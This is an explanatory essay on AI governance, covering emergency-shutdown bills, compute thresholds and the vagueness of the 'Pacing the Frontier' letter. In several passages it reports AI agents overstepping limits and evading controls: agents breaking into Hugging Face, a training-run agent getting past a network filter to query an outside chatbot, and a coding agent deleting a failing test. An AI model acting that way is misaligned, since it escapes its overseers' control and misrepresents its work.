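OpenAI first treated a model as having reached its High level for hacking on 5 February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached that level. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.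 Only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

OpenAI's Critical label therefore followed a trigger written in advance, and the August limits on internal work broadly did too. The release is harder to judge, because it was consistent with the 2025 framework only if Astra's new controls were good enough for a Critical model, and OpenAI both set that standard and decided it had met it. OpenAI had also announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules, which makes it even harder to check the release against a fixed text.

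As far as the public record shows, OpenAI improvised the longer pauses, which no published rule required. After the July intrusion, it paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task) for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and soon paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

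These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop quickly when it wants to. They also cast doubt on whether written triggers are always necessary, since OpenAI did more after an alarming incident than its framework had clearly required. But competitors and regulators couldn't plan around pauses that nobody had announced in advance. OpenAI's condition for ending the September pause was that it felt confident in its additional safeguards, and nobody outside the company could verify whether that condition was met.

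### Emergency powers in two bills

An emergency power lets an official act once a condition is met but usually doesn't require them to, so it is only part of a trigger-based rule. Two bills from July 2026 would create such powers over AI.

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or company's own use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also before the House, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), order a shutdown or a milder step after an incident.

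| Part | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe | An incident that has happened outside testing |
| Threshold | A present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Loss of control, hiding from monitoring or resisting shutdown also count, even without harm |
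| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Action | May suspend or restrict the model | May order a proportionate response, up to shutdown |
| Verification | No inspection tied to the order, though the largest developers have a licensed outside assessor | Audit, remote monitoring data, on-site inspection or other forensic review after a company confirms that it has complied |
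| Lifting condition | The order must state one, and also expires | None |

The FRONTIER Act has the more careful timetable. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, which binds the developer on delivery. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide the case. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, so if both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days to issue a final order before it expires. The final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. The Secretary must lift an order early if the developer meets its conditions or the danger has passed.

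Its threshold is less precise than it looks, because the Secretary has to judge whether a risk of 50 deaths is "foreseeable and material", which can't be measured directly. If the Commerce Department has published methods for assessing such risks, a final order must include an assessment that uses them, but the emergency section doesn't require the department to publish any.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill would let the government see a great deal but act only on large events. Developers would have to report a stolen model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, whereas a suspension would require the prospect of a catastrophe. Some gap between the two thresholds makes sense, because filing a report is a much smaller burden than stopping work. As an intermediate step, officials could order an extra outside assessment of one of the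 largest developers after an incident. But the essay is right that a string of minor escapes might never justify a suspension.

The text of the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have happened before the shutdown power can be used, although Rep. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". If the first incident is an engineered outbreak, shutting down the model afterwards won't help much.

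The bill defines loss of control very broadly, covering any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that includes a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a shutdown would be unlikely in that case, but the company would still have to report the incident within 15 days.

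The two powers would therefore work better together. The FRONTIER Act covers internal models and dangers that haven't yet caused harm, while the AI Kill Switch Act covers smaller incidents and requires companies to build the switch. An escape like July's would probably count as a reportable loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, because the Act exempts tests only in its clause on deceptive models.

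Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act might narrow some of these gaps. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting, but neither that account nor Broadband Breakfast's summary of her outline mentions a change to the emergency power. Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, but it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

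A few bills reverse the usual order by stopping development first and letting it restart when a condition is met. According to Crowell & Moring, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public from AI risks. It is easy to verify that an agency exists, but it can exist for years without making anything safe, so Congress could end the pause by setting up a weak one.

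### Why thresholds age

Most American rules on frontier models use a threshold based on training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the June draft of the federal bill did the same, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

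A dangerous model could eventually fall well below a fixed compute threshold, because a given capability takes less compute each year as methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10^25, in two years. The paper's uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months implies a reduction by a factor of between about 3 and 28 over the same period.

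Training compute also doesn't measure the gains from using more compute to run a model. A developer can let a finished model reason for an hour instead of a minute, or run a hundred copies and keep the best answer. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used for later rounds of training, including reinforcement learning, but not the compute used to run the finished model. A model might fail a hacking test on a budget of $10 but pass it with $10,000. A capability threshold should therefore state how much testers may spend, and the amount should be close to what a serious attacker could afford.

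An agency can update a threshold faster than a legislature can, provided that the law lets it move the threshold in the right direction. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it would protect small developers, because cheaper computing will allow more of them to reach 10^26 with fairly ordinary models, but it would not extend the rules to a dangerous model that needs less compute. Reviews would take place at least every two years, long enough for about five and a half doublings of METR's time horizon at the 131-day rate, and any change would take another 180 days to come into effect.

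The European approach handles this better. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU uses a lower threshold and can also designate a smaller model directly if it poses a systemic risk. Developers dislike this added discretion, but it lets officials respond to a model that the threshold missed.

The AI Kill Switch Act bases its threshold on cost instead, covering systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If those prices halve, a developer can use twice as much computing power without reaching the threshold, so the rule loosens automatically. The Secretary would have to update the definition every year and could tighten or loosen it.

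Capability tests go out of date in a different way. A test is useful as a trigger only while some models pass it and others fail, and METR has already run short of tasks that the best models can't do. When a test becomes too easy, a high score no longer shows whether a model is slightly or vastly above the threshold. Companies then have to say what they can't rule out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra in August. This is a sensible precaution, but the rule now depends on how much doubt a company will tolerate, which is much harder to write down than a score.

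Training compute is still useful for deciding which models to test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require any developer above a compute threshold to put its model through an Energy Department testing programme before release. The threshold can be crude because crossing it leads only to a test.

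### Clauses that force a review or an end date

A law can force a later decision by setting a review or expiry date. The June federal draft's block on state laws would expire after three years, Roll Call (2026) reported. In the FRONTIER Act, the power to issue emergency orders is permanent, but each order expires.

For AI, the power to issue orders should probably not expire. If it did, it might lapse just before someone needed it, and renewing it would mean getting past the same veto points again. An individual order should be harder to continue, because it restricts a particular company for a particular reason.

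The measurements need reviewing most often. OpenAI went from its first model rated High for hacking to its first rated Critical in 208 days, so a review held every two years could have missed the whole change. The FRONTIER Act deals with this partly by requiring a yearly review of the minimum standards for company safety frameworks. It would also require the government to revoke an assessor's licence if new technology had made the assessor's methods obsolete.

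A review could itself have a trigger. For example, the law could require a new test within 60 days once any model scores above 80% on the current one. Reviews would then happen more often when AI improved faster, and officials wouldn't need to guess the right interval.

### What a trigger needs from government

For a trigger to work, someone has to tell the government that the threshold has been crossed. The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is slow when an agent can break into a network over a weekend. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary within 72 hours. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need such an assessor, so a small company with a very dangerous model would report its own incidents.

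The government also needs people who can check the information it receives. The FRONTIER Act relies largely on private assessors, which developers hire and the government licenses. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that assessors would judge whether the largest companies' safety practices are good enough. Other large developers would only have to show an auditor that they had followed their own frameworks.

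An assessor that depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to report a safety problem. The bill partly offsets this by putting the assessor's licence at risk if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The bill also protects assessors from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. That should attract more firms to a field with few qualified people, but it removes one reason to be careful.

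Private assessors can't entirely replace public ones, because the Secretary of Commerce needs staff who can tell whether an alarm is justified. One modest step is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Rep. Whitesides's office says would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track how far AI systems are improving themselves. Nat Purser, who works on US policy at AVERI, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. If she is right, a testing team that was large enough in 2026 may be too small a year later, even if the number of companies stays the same.

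Exercises would show whether a shutdown order works in practice. If a hospital group runs its bookings on an AI model, CISA needs to know that before it orders the model shut down, and the hospital needs an older model or a manual system to fall back on. The AI Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and a move to backup systems. It requires companies to maintain a switch, but not to rehearse using it. A yearly drill on one system would be cheap and might reveal that the switch doesn't work.

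### Abuse, false alarms and inaction

An official who can stop a company's main product can also threaten to do so for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to one cabinet member, who would have to consult an Under Secretary but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary would have to send a provisional order to Congress within three days but wouldn't have to publish it. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days to a bad order that the public might never see.

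Expiry dates help less when renewal is easy. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. The FRONTIER Act is stricter because it requires a new finding every 90 days, and a developer could challenge the finding in court. The AI Kill Switch Act lets companies go to court within 60 days of an order, but the order could last indefinitely.

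The FRONTIER Act would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own procedure. That would discourage improvised measures like June's export restrictions. But if a court struck down the procedure, the government would have no other way to restrict a model over such a risk.

False alarms are likely even with good tests, because very dangerous models are presumably rare. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous enough to justify an order, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 90 dangerous ones and 495 safe ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. If a second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, both tests would flag 81 dangerous models and about 25 safe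 ones, so about 77% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous.

Real tests often share blind spots, so the improvement would be smaller. The calculation still supports starting with a mild step, such as a two-week delay while another team repeats the test, and reserving shutdowns for confirmed cases. The AI Kill Switch Act allows for this by including steps short of a shutdown, such as slowing a system down or disabling one capability.

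A rule that triggers the wrong steps can make matters worse, as one did in China in January 2016. The new rule stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the second limit closed the market. The market closed early twice in four days, and regulators suspended the rule. Similarly, a developer that expected a rule to halt AI releases could release its model early to avoid the halt.

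Officials may also do nothing when a threshold is crossed. Countries in the euro had agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income or face a procedure that could end in fines. France and Germany broke the limit, and in November 2003 the finance ministers voted to put the procedure on hold. The indicator and threshold were clear, but the ministers would have had to punish their own colleagues. A Secretary of Commerce would face similar pressure, because the president can dismiss the Secretary and may see the company as an asset in the competition with China. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry.

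Making the action automatic would solve this, but it would also trigger the action on false alarms. A better compromise is to let officials refuse but make them explain why. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has 14 days to answer a suspended developer's request to lift an order, but the emergency section sets no deadline for answering an assessor who warns of an imminent catastrophe. Congress could require a written answer within a week, with a copy to the committees that receive the orders, so that any reasons for refusing would be on record before anyone knew whether the warning was right.

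## What makes a policy proposal vague

A proposal is vague if its wording fits several policies with materially different effects. Anyone who writes a trigger has to choose an indicator, a threshold and a person to decide, but public campaigns on AI usually start with much less, often a single sentence that thousands of people can sign. If two supporters each turned that sentence into a law, and one would vote against the other's law, the sentence is vague. Each law would be a specified version of the proposal, meaning one complete policy that fits its wording.

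### Four complaints about wording

Critics call proposals vague for several unrelated reasons. One is an unclear boundary. For example, a rule might say "Developers of advanced AI must report serious incidents." GPT-6 Astra clearly counts as advanced, unlike a spam filter, but it's unclear whether a two-year-old model that a hospital still uses does. Philosophers usually reserve the word "vagueness" for this problem. Their standard example is a heap of sand, which is still a heap after losing any one grain. A threshold such as 10^26 training operations makes the boundary precise, although a model just below it will be almost identical to one just above.

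Other sentences can be read in two ways, as in "Companies must test every frontier model before deployment." Deployment can mean release to customers or use by the company's own staff. On the first reading, a company would never have to test an internal model like the one in July's intrusion. The drafter has to choose one of the meanings, because adding a number wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

A proposal can also be vague because parts are missing, even when every word in it is clear. For example, "An independent auditor must examine every model trained with more than 10^26 operations" leaves open who pays the auditor, what happens to a model that fails, and who punishes a company that skips the audit. The White House accord similarly promises outside auditors but sets no common testing method.

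A proposal can be general without being vague, and generality is often harmless. "Nobody may use an AI system to commit fraud" covers every AI system and every kind of fraud, but courts have long experience of deciding what fraud is. Narrow wording can be the bigger problem. In the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, complains that OpenAI asks for regulation of artificial general intelligence or of models above some threshold, which leaves out everything the company already sells.

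### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In two short paragraphs, the signers write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request is for the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

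The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the page that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day. Employees of Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later reached 1,386. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

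Most employees did not sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints a count of early signatures, which amounted to 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

The signers wanted governments to prepare the means to slow AI development later, which is preparedness in the public health sense. They did not ask anyone to slow down in July. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote beside his signature that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet.

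Some readers missed this distinction or ignored it. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* quotes the words "deliberately pace" and adds "slow down" in brackets, as if the two meant the same thing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a framework "capable of throttling AI development". This description is fair to the text, but a hurried reader could easily take it as a call to start throttling.

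### What the letter leaves open

Most obviously, the letter specifies no date, budget or responsible agency, and it doesn't settle who would use the tools or when. A government could claim to have met the request either by funding a small research programme on monitoring AI chips or by negotiating a treaty with China. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) objects that people this senior could have proposed a date or a first draft of the criteria.

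It is also unclear when "automated AI development" begins. As Nolan notes, Anthropic had already reported in June that its Claude models wrote most of the code merged into its codebase. Someone could reasonably conclude that automated development has begun there, while others could put the start much later, when people no longer choose what the systems work on.

Then there is the word "pace". Seventy signers left public comments at launch, and they had quite different policies in mind:

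- Leo Gao of OpenAI wants everyone to "coordinate to slow down the race".
- Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thinks the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.
- Grace Atwood of Anthropic writes that slowing down doesn't mean less research and development. She wants the industry to move more of its effort into safety.
- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now.
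- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take, or whether automated research is the right thing to pace.
- Danny Sawyer of Google expects pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful. He signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

Sawyer might well vote against Carroll's law, so the letter meets the definition of a vague proposal. Even "international" has more than one reading. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with, while Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic writes that the effort has to be global. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed and noted that "much more clarity will be needed" about the phrase. People with strong or unusual views may have been more likely to comment, so the other signers could be closer to agreement than this sample suggests.

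### Evasive, or ambiguous on purpose

Nate Soares went through the letter clause by clause, in comments that Mowshowitz reprints. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless developers stop building it. He calls the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but evasive about the danger. He thinks a reader who has just heard about Hugging Face will take "emerging risks" to mean AI agents that escape from a test, while many signers mean machines that could replace humanity.

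Soares also objects to the mild opening, in which the signers write that a better future "is not guaranteed". He says that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20% and others above 90%, and that officials would close a bridge immediately if its engineers disagreed this way about the chance of collapse. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control, and he dismisses "pace" as a weasel word.

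Mowshowitz shares most of Soares's fears and prefers his version of that clause, but thinks many people would not have signed the letter if it had said "stop". He describes the phrase about emerging risks as "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defends the choice because people who disagree about how bad things are can all support getting ready. He likes "pace" for the same reason, since it doesn't commit anyone to a pause or a shutdown.

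Which of them is right depends on the letter's purpose. It informs the public poorly, since a reader could finish it without learning that some signers fear human extinction. It is better at showing how many insiders want governments to prepare. A public letter inevitably does both, and the organisers chose to be less candid to gain signatures.

Other critics doubt the motives behind it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote, "They could just stop." David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council, made a similar argument in September, after Amodei published an essay that took up the letter's title. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, because they were the frontier. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was a bid for regulatory capture,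 in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post and agrees with it.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September partly support Sacks, but they don't show how long two companies could stop. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about nine points behind GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch index, or roughly eight months of progress at 14 points a year. A pause of a few months might do the leaders little harm, even allowing for some error in the index. They would probably lose their lead if they paused for a year or two, and Google could overtake them sooner.

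The charge of regulatory capture is hard to test against the letter because nothing in its text burdens a small company or protects a large one. The suspicion is about who will write the details that the letter leaves out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts rules that only rich incumbents can afford to follow. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is right about commercial pressure but doesn't trust the industry to restrain itself. Karpf notes that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf finds "the vague shape of a good idea" in Amodei's proposals but sees problems in the details. For example, Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

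### The 2023 pause letter

An earlier letter was much more specific. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers, eventually more than 30,000 people, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for "at least 6 months", and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The letter therefore specified how long the pause should last, which systems it covered, who should act and what should happen if the labs didn't comply.

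It still had gaps. "At least" set no upper limit. OpenAI hadn't published how much computing power it had used to train GPT-4, so another company couldn't be sure whether its next model would be "more powerful". "Powerful" could also refer to either computing power or performance.

The letter's detail gave critics specific points to challenge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, asked why the pause should last six months instead of six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. The linguist Emily Bender thought the letter was full of hype about AI's power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, refused to sign because he thought it asked for far too little. No leading developer paused. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*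 that the idea of pausing "made little sense back then" because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them during a pause.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on AI systems that far surpass people. It received more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that the signers changed with the ideas in each text.

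| Statement | What the signers wanted | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who signed |
|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | No training of systems beyond GPT-4 for at least 6 months | None |
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | The world to treat extinction from AI as a priority | All three |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | None |
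| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for pacing automated AI development | Anthropic's |

Leaders of AI companies seem much more willing to sign a text that doesn't restrict them. Four statements are a small sample, and much changed between 2023 and 2026. But Amodei refused to sign the pause letter and signed the *Statement on AI Risk* two months later, so a change of mind about the danger can't fully explain the difference.

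The table also weakens part of Mowshowitz's defence. The *Statement on AI Risk* explicitly named extinction, and all three company heads signed it. At least in 2023, a statement apparently didn't have to be vague about the danger to attract powerful signers, though it may have had to be vague about the remedy. The 2026 letter may use milder language because its organisers had the harder task of asking a sceptical White House for help.

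Besides attracting famous names, open wording can show people that others share their view. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help create "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A Google engineer who would support a slowdown may keep quiet if she thinks nobody at OpenAI agrees. Once hundreds of people at both companies have signed the same text, they can start negotiating openly, though they still have to find out which policies they agree on.

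### Rules and standards

Lawyers have argued about open and precise wording for much longer. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide what the law requires. They decide beforehand if the law is a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves the decision to a court afterwards. A rule takes more effort to write because somebody has to work out the right limit, but a standard takes more effort to use because every driver and judge has to work out what "excessive" means.

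A simplified version of his comparison fits in one line. Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, while a standard costs *S* and *s*. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases is greater than

*N* = (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*)

If a rule costs 10 units to write and 0.1 per case to apply, and a standard costs 1 unit to write and 1 per case to apply, the rule becomes cheaper after ten cases. Millions of people drive, so a speed limit is well worth writing. But frontier AI has only a few developers, and if the technology makes a rule obsolete within a year, after only five cases, the rule will have cost more than the standard.

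A standard can also cover a technology that its drafters never imagined. In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the American east coast. Working radios would have picked up the weather warnings, but the tugs had none. No statute required radios, and most tug owners didn't supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a famous negligence case, an appeals court still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment.

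California's vetoed AI bill, SB 1047, combined the two approaches. It used numerical thresholds to set its scope, covering models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. It would have held the developers of those models to a standard, requiring them to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The threshold gives developers more certainty, but fixed compute thresholds become outdated. Governor Newsom also objected that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, warned in her comment against "arbitrary thresholds" that miss the real risk.

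A "reasonable care" standard stays useful longer than a specific rule because it can take account of lessons that legislators could not have written into a rule in 2024. For example, after several companies had disclosed what went wrong in 2026, a developer that left a hacking test connected to the internet in 2027 would struggle to persuade a court that it had been careful.

The standard is slow and gives little guidance. The ruling in *The T.J. Hooper* came more than four years after the storm, long enough for METR's time horizon to double about 12 times at the 131-day rate. By the time a court explained what care an AI model required, the model might no longer be in use, and the harm would already have happened. A legislature could reduce these problems by keeping the broad duty in the statute and having an agency publish yearly guidance on how to meet it.

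Kaplow's argument gives only limited support to an open letter. "Reasonable care" is broad, but the legal system supplies a court to interpret it, a procedure for bringing a claim and damages for a breach. "Pace the frontier" is open in the same way, but it has none of these, and nobody has the authority to settle what it means.

### Who fills in the blanks

Diplomats sometimes leave a disagreement unresolved so that everyone can sign. After the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, UN Security Council Resolution 242 called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel's supporters took this to mean some of the territories, while Arab governments took it to mean all of them, which is also the natural reading of the French text. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, and the dispute over that phrase has lasted more than half a century.

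A vague proposal can also have majority public support when no specific version of it does. Suppose that 70% of voters favour "pacing AI". Of all voters, 30% want safety tests before release, 25% want a limit on training and 15% want a ban. If each group rejects the other two policies, none of the three has majority support. Real voters are usually more flexible, and many who want a ban would accept tests as a start, but a politician still can't tell from the 70% figure which bill would pass.

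A survey experiment could measure this by asking a random half of participants about pacing AI and the other half about a particular law, such as a six-week delay before each release. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI. The writer Jasmine Sun says in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that Americans broadly want AI companies under control but have no opinion on embedded evaluators or funding for government testers. She is probably right, but this is her impression, without survey data to support it.

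Older research on other subjects supports this. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, surveyed voters in two American cities and found that about 95% or more agreed with general principles such as majority rule and the right of minorities to criticise. Agreement fell sharply on concrete questions, such as whether a Communist should be allowed to run for mayor. More recently, wider background checks for gun buyers were very popular in national polls, but when Maine and Nevada voted on specific laws in 2016, the yes side got 48% and just over 50% respectively. Both states have many gun owners and opponents campaigned hard, so the wording doesn't explain the whole gap, though an AI law would also face a hard campaign.

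Whoever turns a phrase into a policy gains power from other people's support for the phrase. For an international agreement on AI, Dossier expects the signers themselves to staff the committees, since few other people know enough. For a national law, a committee chair or an agency might decide what the phrase means, with the best-funded companies sending the most detailed advice.

The process began within seven weeks of the letter. In his September essay, Amodei linked to the letter and wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, though he added that this didn't mean halting training. The letter had asked only for tools. Some signers may well have agreed with him by then, given what they had since learned about the Hugging Face break-in. But he was using the letter's title to call for a slowdown, and some people may have signed because the letter didn't call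 for one.

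## How to judge a proposal that is too vague to assess

Someone who is undecided about "pacing the frontier" may be unsure what the phrase means or whether the policy would work. Evidence about effects reduces only the doubt about whether it would work. A flawless study of six-month pauses would show whether such a pause makes AI safer, but not whether the July letter will lead to a pause or to a research budget for monitoring chips. The sponsors can reduce doubt about the meaning by publishing a draft, answering questions or saying which policies they would oppose.

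People who confuse these doubts tend to argue without making progress. A critic says that a pause would let China catch up, and a supporter replies that nobody asked for a pause. Both may be right, because the critic has judged one specified version of the proposal and the supporter has another in mind.

### From a phrase to a verdict

It helps to start with what the proposal leaves out. A binding AI policy needs an answer to each of these questions:

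- Who does it bind?
- Which activity does it cover?
- What is the threshold?
- Who decides that someone has crossed it?
- How does anyone check compliance?
- What is the penalty?
- When does it end?
- Who pays?

The next step is to write a few plausible specified versions, each complete enough for a company's lawyer to say what the company must do on Monday morning. Most people will write the version they hope for or the one they fear, so it is worth asking someone on the other side to add one. The reader then judges each version on its own, compared with what would probably happen without it, and estimates how likely the proposal is to turn into each. The value of the vague proposal is the weighted average

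*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

where each *v* is the value of one version, each *w* is its likelihood, and the likelihoods add up to 1.

Suppose a campaign asks Congress to "rein in risky AI research", which could turn into any of three laws. A testing law would give outsiders six weeks to examine each new model before its developer used it for research. A reporting law would make companies publish a yearly account of how much of their research AI does. A permit law would let one official stop any company's research indefinitely, with no appeal. Maya and Tom, two invented voters, agree about the value of all three:

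| Law | Value | Maya's weight | Tom's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing law | +4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reporting law | +1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Permit law | −5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | | +1.3 | −1.4 |

Maya should support the campaign and Tom should oppose it, even though they would vote the same way on every actual law. They disagree only about which law the campaign will produce, so another study of the benefits of testing wouldn't settle their disagreement. If the reporting law's weight stays at 0.3 and the testing law's weight is *p*, the average is 9*p* − 3.2, which is positive when *p* is above about 0.36. Maya's estimate is 0.5, but she only needs to be confident that the true figure is above about 0.36.

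Waiting for the text would be worth about the same to Maya and Tom. If Maya could back the testing or reporting law and block the permit law, her expected value would rise from 1.3 to 2.3. Tom's would rise from 0, his value if he rejects the campaign outright, to 1.1. These figures assume that their opposition would stop a bad law, but two voters are unlikely to have that much influence.

The method can lead to four verdicts. The reader can endorse the proposal if its average stays above zero for every set of weights they find plausible, or reject it if the average stays below zero. If the sign depends on the weights, the reader can endorse on conditions. For example, Maya and Tom might support the campaign only if companies could appeal to a court, which would rule out the permit law. If they divided that law's weight between the other two in proportion to their existing weights, Maya's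 average would be about 2.9 and Tom's 2.2, so both would sign.

A condition is only useful if someone has to respect it. Some of the comments on the July letter were effectively conditions, but their signers still counted towards the total. Withholding judgement is the better choice when a draft is due soon and little will go wrong in the meantime. The drawback is that the people who didn't withhold judgement will decide the missing details.

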